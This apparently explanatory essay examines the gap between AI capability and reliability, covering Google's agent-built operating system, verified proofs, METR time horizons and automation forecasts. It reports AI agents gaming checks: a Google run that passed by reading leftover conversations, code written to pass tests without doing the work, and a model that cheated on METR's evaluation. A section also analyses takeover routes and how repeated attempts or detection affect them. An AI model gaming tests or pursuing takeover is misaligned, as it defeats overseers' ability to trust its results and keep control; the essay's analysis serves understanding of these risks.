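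### Google's $916 operating system

A product launch from May 2026 shows how hard it is to judge reliability from a demonstration. Google announced in *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)* (2026) that 93 AI agents had written an operating system "from a single prompt". They made 15,314 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap model, which would have cost a customer $916.92. The system could run a version of the video game Doom. The Next Web described it as "not a toy demo" in *Gemini 3.5 Flash doesn’t just write code, it builds entire operating systems* (2026). But Google itself called the system barebones and listed missing features such as sandboxing, which isolates programs from one another for security.

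Three days after the announcement, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argued in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the "single prompt" claim was misleading, because Google mentioned further down in the announcement that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. That remark comes in a passage about how Google organised the team of agents, so it may refer to reusable instructions for the agents rather than to the request for an operating system. Either way, the price leaves out a lot of work that people put into the run.

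The other objections are harder to answer. According to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Google did not define what counted as human intervention or say how many attempts it had made. It also did not check whether the agents had copied any of the many small operating systems available online. It did not release the prompt, the code or the records of the run, so nobody outside the company could investigate.

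The number of attempts matters most for reliability. An operating system costs $917 if every run works, but about $4,600 if only one in five does, plus the time needed to find out which run worked. Google did disclose one earlier run, which finished "suspiciously quickly" because the agents had read leftover conversations from previous attempts. The system built correctly, so this false positive passed the obvious test, and Google caught it only because the speed looked odd. Google then added safeguards against cheating and ran the job again. Its agent team includes an "auditor" that looks for code written to pass tests without doing the work, which Google describes as a notorious habit of language models.

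The Princeton team nevertheless credited Google for publishing the cost, and concluded that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. That conclusion is reasonable because one success is good evidence of capability, though Google's post gives almost no evidence about reliability.

Google's later results are easier to trust because they can be checked against outside standards. In an August follow-up, Google (2026) reported that its agent teams had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, and that it had verified one of the solutions with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It also reported that the teams had built a simulated processor whose timing differed from real hardware's by 0.71%.

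### When one success is enough

Mathematics is the clearest case in which unreliability hardly matters, because a model that fails 999 times and succeeds once has still proved the theorem. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so f in the verifier formula is effectively zero and every accepted proof is correct.

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that settles how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) must grow with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, and by 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many expected the true exponent to be 2, but OpenAI proved that it is 9/4, or 2.25.

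Human researchers had already re-proved the upper half of this result, that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and Shpilka (2026) explained the method in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The complete result is checked through a proof in Lean. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt that proof and ran it through two separate checking programs, which both accepted it.

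People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the headline claim, but this is much less work than checking a 111-page paper. Maier found the statement short and readable. As an example of what can happen without formal checking, he notes that OpenAI withdrew three unformalised algebraic geometry papers in October after a sign error was found.

Failed attempts still cost money. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each had cost under $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving. Even if it had solved only one in ten, each solution would have cost less than $20,000, including the failed attempts.

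Searching for software flaws has the same structure. An agent can try a suspected attack on a test copy of a program, and one successful attack proves that the flaw exists. A repair, however, has to block every version of the attack and leave the rest of the program working.

This asymmetry also applies to deliberate harm, because an attacker needs only one way into a system and its defenders have to close them all. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) adds that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, the slow process behind the newsletter's forecast of gradual economic change. The capability–reliability gap is therefore less reassuring about misuse than about sudden job losses.

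### Does unreliability prevent an AI takeover?

Two writers separately argue that the gap makes AI systems unlikely to seize power from humanity. Nathan Witkin, who wrote the Arachne Mag article, argues that if AI can't be trusted with ordinary office work, it won't carry out the thousands or millions of precise, high-stakes actions that a takeover would require. Skorburg considers several routes to a takeover, including an AI running a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught and an AI compromising every computer on Earth at once. He concludes that every route requires reliable AI, and that in the areas that matter for a takeover, reliability is improving much more slowly than capability.

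If a plan needs 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, with no chance to repair mistakes, the whole plan works about once in 23,000 attempts. But AI systems can make many attempts, and many copies can run at once. With 100,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success (pass@k, where k is the number of attempts) is about 99%. A very unreliable system can therefore be dangerous if a single success is enough to cause harm.

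Whether the reply works depends on what happens after a failure. A failed proof does the mathematician no harm, but a failed takeover attempt may alert people who can stop the other attempts. If copies try one after another, and each attempt has a 1% chance of exposing the effort and ending it, the chance of a success before exposure is only about 0.4%, however many copies there are. Copies that act simultaneously could do better, since one might succeed before anyone responds to the rest. Systems that notice and repair their own mistakes could also do better.

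Making many attempts helps when one success is enough, as with breaking into a single poorly defended system, but not when a plan has to work everywhere at once, such as compromising every computer, because each extra target is another chance to fail. Witkin and Skorburg's argument is therefore strongest for plans that must stay secret for a long time or succeed everywhere, and only if people detect failed attempts and act on them.

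Skorburg doesn't expect the gap to protect people forever, and he thinks it makes another kind of harm more likely. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh between decisive risks, such as a takeover, and accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society. Unreliable agents in weapons or infrastructure could cause serious accidents without any plan. He worries most that organisations will rebuild human work around AI to make it reliable, and hand over responsibilities they can't easily take back.

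## What the gap implies for economic forecasts and timelines

Many forecasts of when AI will automate whole jobs rest on a measurement called the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, measured as the time a person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it gives an 80% chance. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

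### How the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model. An agent runs the same risk of failing during each minute of a task, counted in human minutes, so its success rate decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time. If H is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task, then:

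- chance of success = (1/2)^(t/H)

Under this formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth. An agent that completes half of ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of three-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than nine minutes.

METR's measurements are less favourable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column below adds the values expected under constant risk.

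| Model | 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | 80% horizon under constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 124 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |

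Every model fails on short tasks more often than a constant risk of failure would predict. Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which raises t/H in the formula to a power k. If k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and changed little as models improved. Persuaded by these results, Ord gave up his original hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

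If k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is between a sixth and a seventh of the 50% horizon, which is close to what METR measured for most models. The 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, so the agent with a ten-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about half a minute instead of nine minutes.

Nobody knows whether half a minute is right. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. Hamilton objects that the error rate on METR's curve approaches zero for easy tasks, although even the best systems make some random errors. An agent that fails 2% of the time on even the shortest tasks has no 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects them to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80%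 horizons.

An 80% horizon measures accuracy across tasks of a given length, but it is little guide to whether an agent will succeed twice in a row on the same task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This mixture could also explain why the risk of failure seems to decline, because the agent fails early on the hardest tasks and the remaining ones are mostly those it is good at.

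METR's test has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. METR also got no usable result for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

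The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But some doublings may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

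### What AI 2027 and its revisions assume

The best-known forecast built on this trend is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The project's time-horizon forecasts use the 80% success level. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Someone replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out at the time that AI 2027's accelerating projection reached four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5.2 reached 66 minutes in December, and the early Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours in April 2026.

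The project's forecasts centre on an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimates of the 80% horizon this required from three years to one and of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

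A rough calculation shows how much the success level matters. Suppose the required task length is one working year, about 2,000 hours, and horizons double every four months from Mythos Preview's level in April 2026:

| Required success rate | When the horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|
| 50% | mid-2028 |
| 80% | spring 2029 |
| 99%, constant risk | summer 2030 |
| 99%, k = 0.6 | end of 2031 |

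Requiring 99% reliability instead of 50% delays automation by about two to three and a half years. That is a long delay for someone planning for 2028, but much shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic change to take. On an exponential trend, ten doublings would close even a thousandfold shortfall. The gap would delay automation for much longer only if it slowed the trend or kept the error rate from falling below some level.

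The bigger problem is that METR's tasks may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. The projected 80% horizon for September 1 was 26.7 hours. Naam estimated that OpenAI's horizon on real research tasks was about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter, and that Google's was about nine minutes.

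OpenAI's announcements also show how wide the gap between claimed capability and success rate can be. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, the company put its agents' success rate at 46% on delegated tasks that take people two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Success varied greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once.

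Naam acknowledges that his comparison may understate what agents can do, because some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. If a fifth of them are, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80% of them, and its measured 80% horizon will look tiny. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so they overstate how well agents would do on office work. The 80% horizon for feasible office work probably lies between the two estimates, but a range from 12 minutes to 27 hours is too wide to support a confident date.

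The AI Futures Project has moved away from time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, and that they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. This largely avoids having to choose a success level, because a correctly measured speed-up already accounts for the time people lose to failures and checking.

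In November the project's forecasters went further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They changed their forecast largely because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the basis for METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

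### Is each further nine as hard as the last?

The Princeton researchers expect each further nine of reliability to be as hard to gain as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%, although the score would rise by only a tenth as much. They therefore reject a straight-line projection of their reliability scores, which would reach 100% in about three years.

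For a while the two views predict almost the same thing. Suppose an agent falls 15 points short of a perfect score. If the shortfall drops by 5 points a year, it will be 10 points after one year, 5 after two and zero after three. If it shrinks by a third each year, it will be 10, then 6.7, then 4.4. Tests with five runs per task could easily miss the difference in the second year. To tell the views apart, testers would have to repeat tasks thousands of times and plot the failure rate on a logarithmic scale, where it follows a straight line if each extra nine of reliability takes the same effort.

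METR's data indirectly support the researchers' view but imply a fairly quick pace. If horizons keep doubling every 129 days, METR's current estimate, and the shape of the curve doesn't change, the failure rate on short tasks of a fixed length falls tenfold every 14 months under constant risk, or every two years if k is 0.6. Going from 90% to the five nines that Kapoor mentioned would then take about five to eight years, so even if each nine is as hard as the last, that does not by itself imply decades. This calculation extends a trend in self-contained software tasks far beyond the success rates anyone has measured, and it would not hold if random errors kept the failure rate above some floor.

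Self-driving cars are the best precedent for how long it can take to add nines of reliability. Karpathy had a perfect Waymo ride in about 2014, but Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the public in Phoenix until 2020. By 2026 it had a strong safety record over more than 270 million miles, though the service still runs only in selected areas. A forecaster who treated the early ride as nearly a product would have been off by years, but it would also have been wrong to conclude that the last nines were out of reach.

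Office software may progress faster than self-driving cars, since companies can copy it instantly and let it practise without endangering anyone. But a bad legal memo may go unnoticed for months, unlike a car crash.

### What the economic data can show

Narayanan and Kapoor treat reliability as only one reason for gradual economic effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote at the ICML conference, Narayanan (2026) used electricity to distinguish invention, the discovery of how something works, from innovation, the development of products that people can use. The capability–reliability gap mostly slows innovation. Even once a good product exists, organisations have to change how they work before it raises output much, as factory owners had to rearrange their production lines to benefit from electric motors.

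Programming data are consistent with this account. Demirer, Yang and Musolff (2026) found that coding activity among developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, rose 180%, while software releases rose only 30%. Unreliability could explain the difference, because people have to review and repair the extra code before customers see it. But releases could lag even if the code were flawless, because someone still has to decide what to build, and customers may not want nearly three times as many new versions.

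National figures are even harder to interpret. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of the range of year-over-year growth for the past two years. That is evidence against a large productivity boom so far, but it doesn't identify the cause. A bank that rejects an agent because it makes mistakes and a bank that hasn't yet changed its approval process both contribute no gain. The figure also doesn't show what productivity would have been without AI.

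Call centres should be an informative case, because Yao and colleagues devised pass^k for customer service work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Unreliability has therefore probably not prevented all substitution, but a 5.3% fall in nearly three years is far from sudden mass replacement. Companies may be automating the easy calls and keeping people for the rest, or adoption may be slow.

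A better test would compare similar firms whose agents are equally accurate but differ in consistency. If reliability is the main obstacle, firms with more consistent agents should remove human checks sooner and gain more, whereas if the main obstacle is reorganisation, consistency should make little difference at first.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts have fared

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's large economic benefits to take a decade or more. Productivity figures since then are consistent with that forecast but support it only weakly, because after two years they would probably look much the same if the benefits were going to take five years.

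Programming is the awkward case for them. In 2024 they described agents as too unreliable to make successful products. Coding agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Anyone who concluded from the 2024 argument that agents would achieve little for ten years would have been badly wrong about software. The argument itself holds up better, since code can be tested and most mistakes can be undone, but they did not predict how quickly those advantages would turn unreliable models into widely used products.

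Forecasts based on trends have also been wrong in both directions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median guess was that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought her software forecasts were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The AI 2027 scenario overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised that figure to about 75%.

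Narayanan and Kapoor's replies this year mostly concern what happens after capabilities improve. Their June essay is titled *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t: Coding agents as normal technology*. In the keynote, Narayanan accepted that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, and he expected the jobs of the future to be radically different. But he argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and that AI would mainly amplify people's abilities.

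That reply is plausible for most of the economy, but it means that if agents became dependable tomorrow, the case for gradual change would depend on how fast companies can reorganise. AI companies have reorganised around coding agents within about two years. They are unusually well placed to do so, but their speed also matters most for AI timelines.

Narayanan and Kapoor's August study presents early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, according to their list of their main essays. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but METR's latest tests gave a similar result. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's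 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said the weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

Events could now settle part of the disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and Lifland and colleagues. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI will have this capability and still expect slow adoption. But Narayanan says his framework applies only if there is no discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR's estimate for Anthropic raises the possibility that the early part of that process has begun, even though agents still fail at much of the work.
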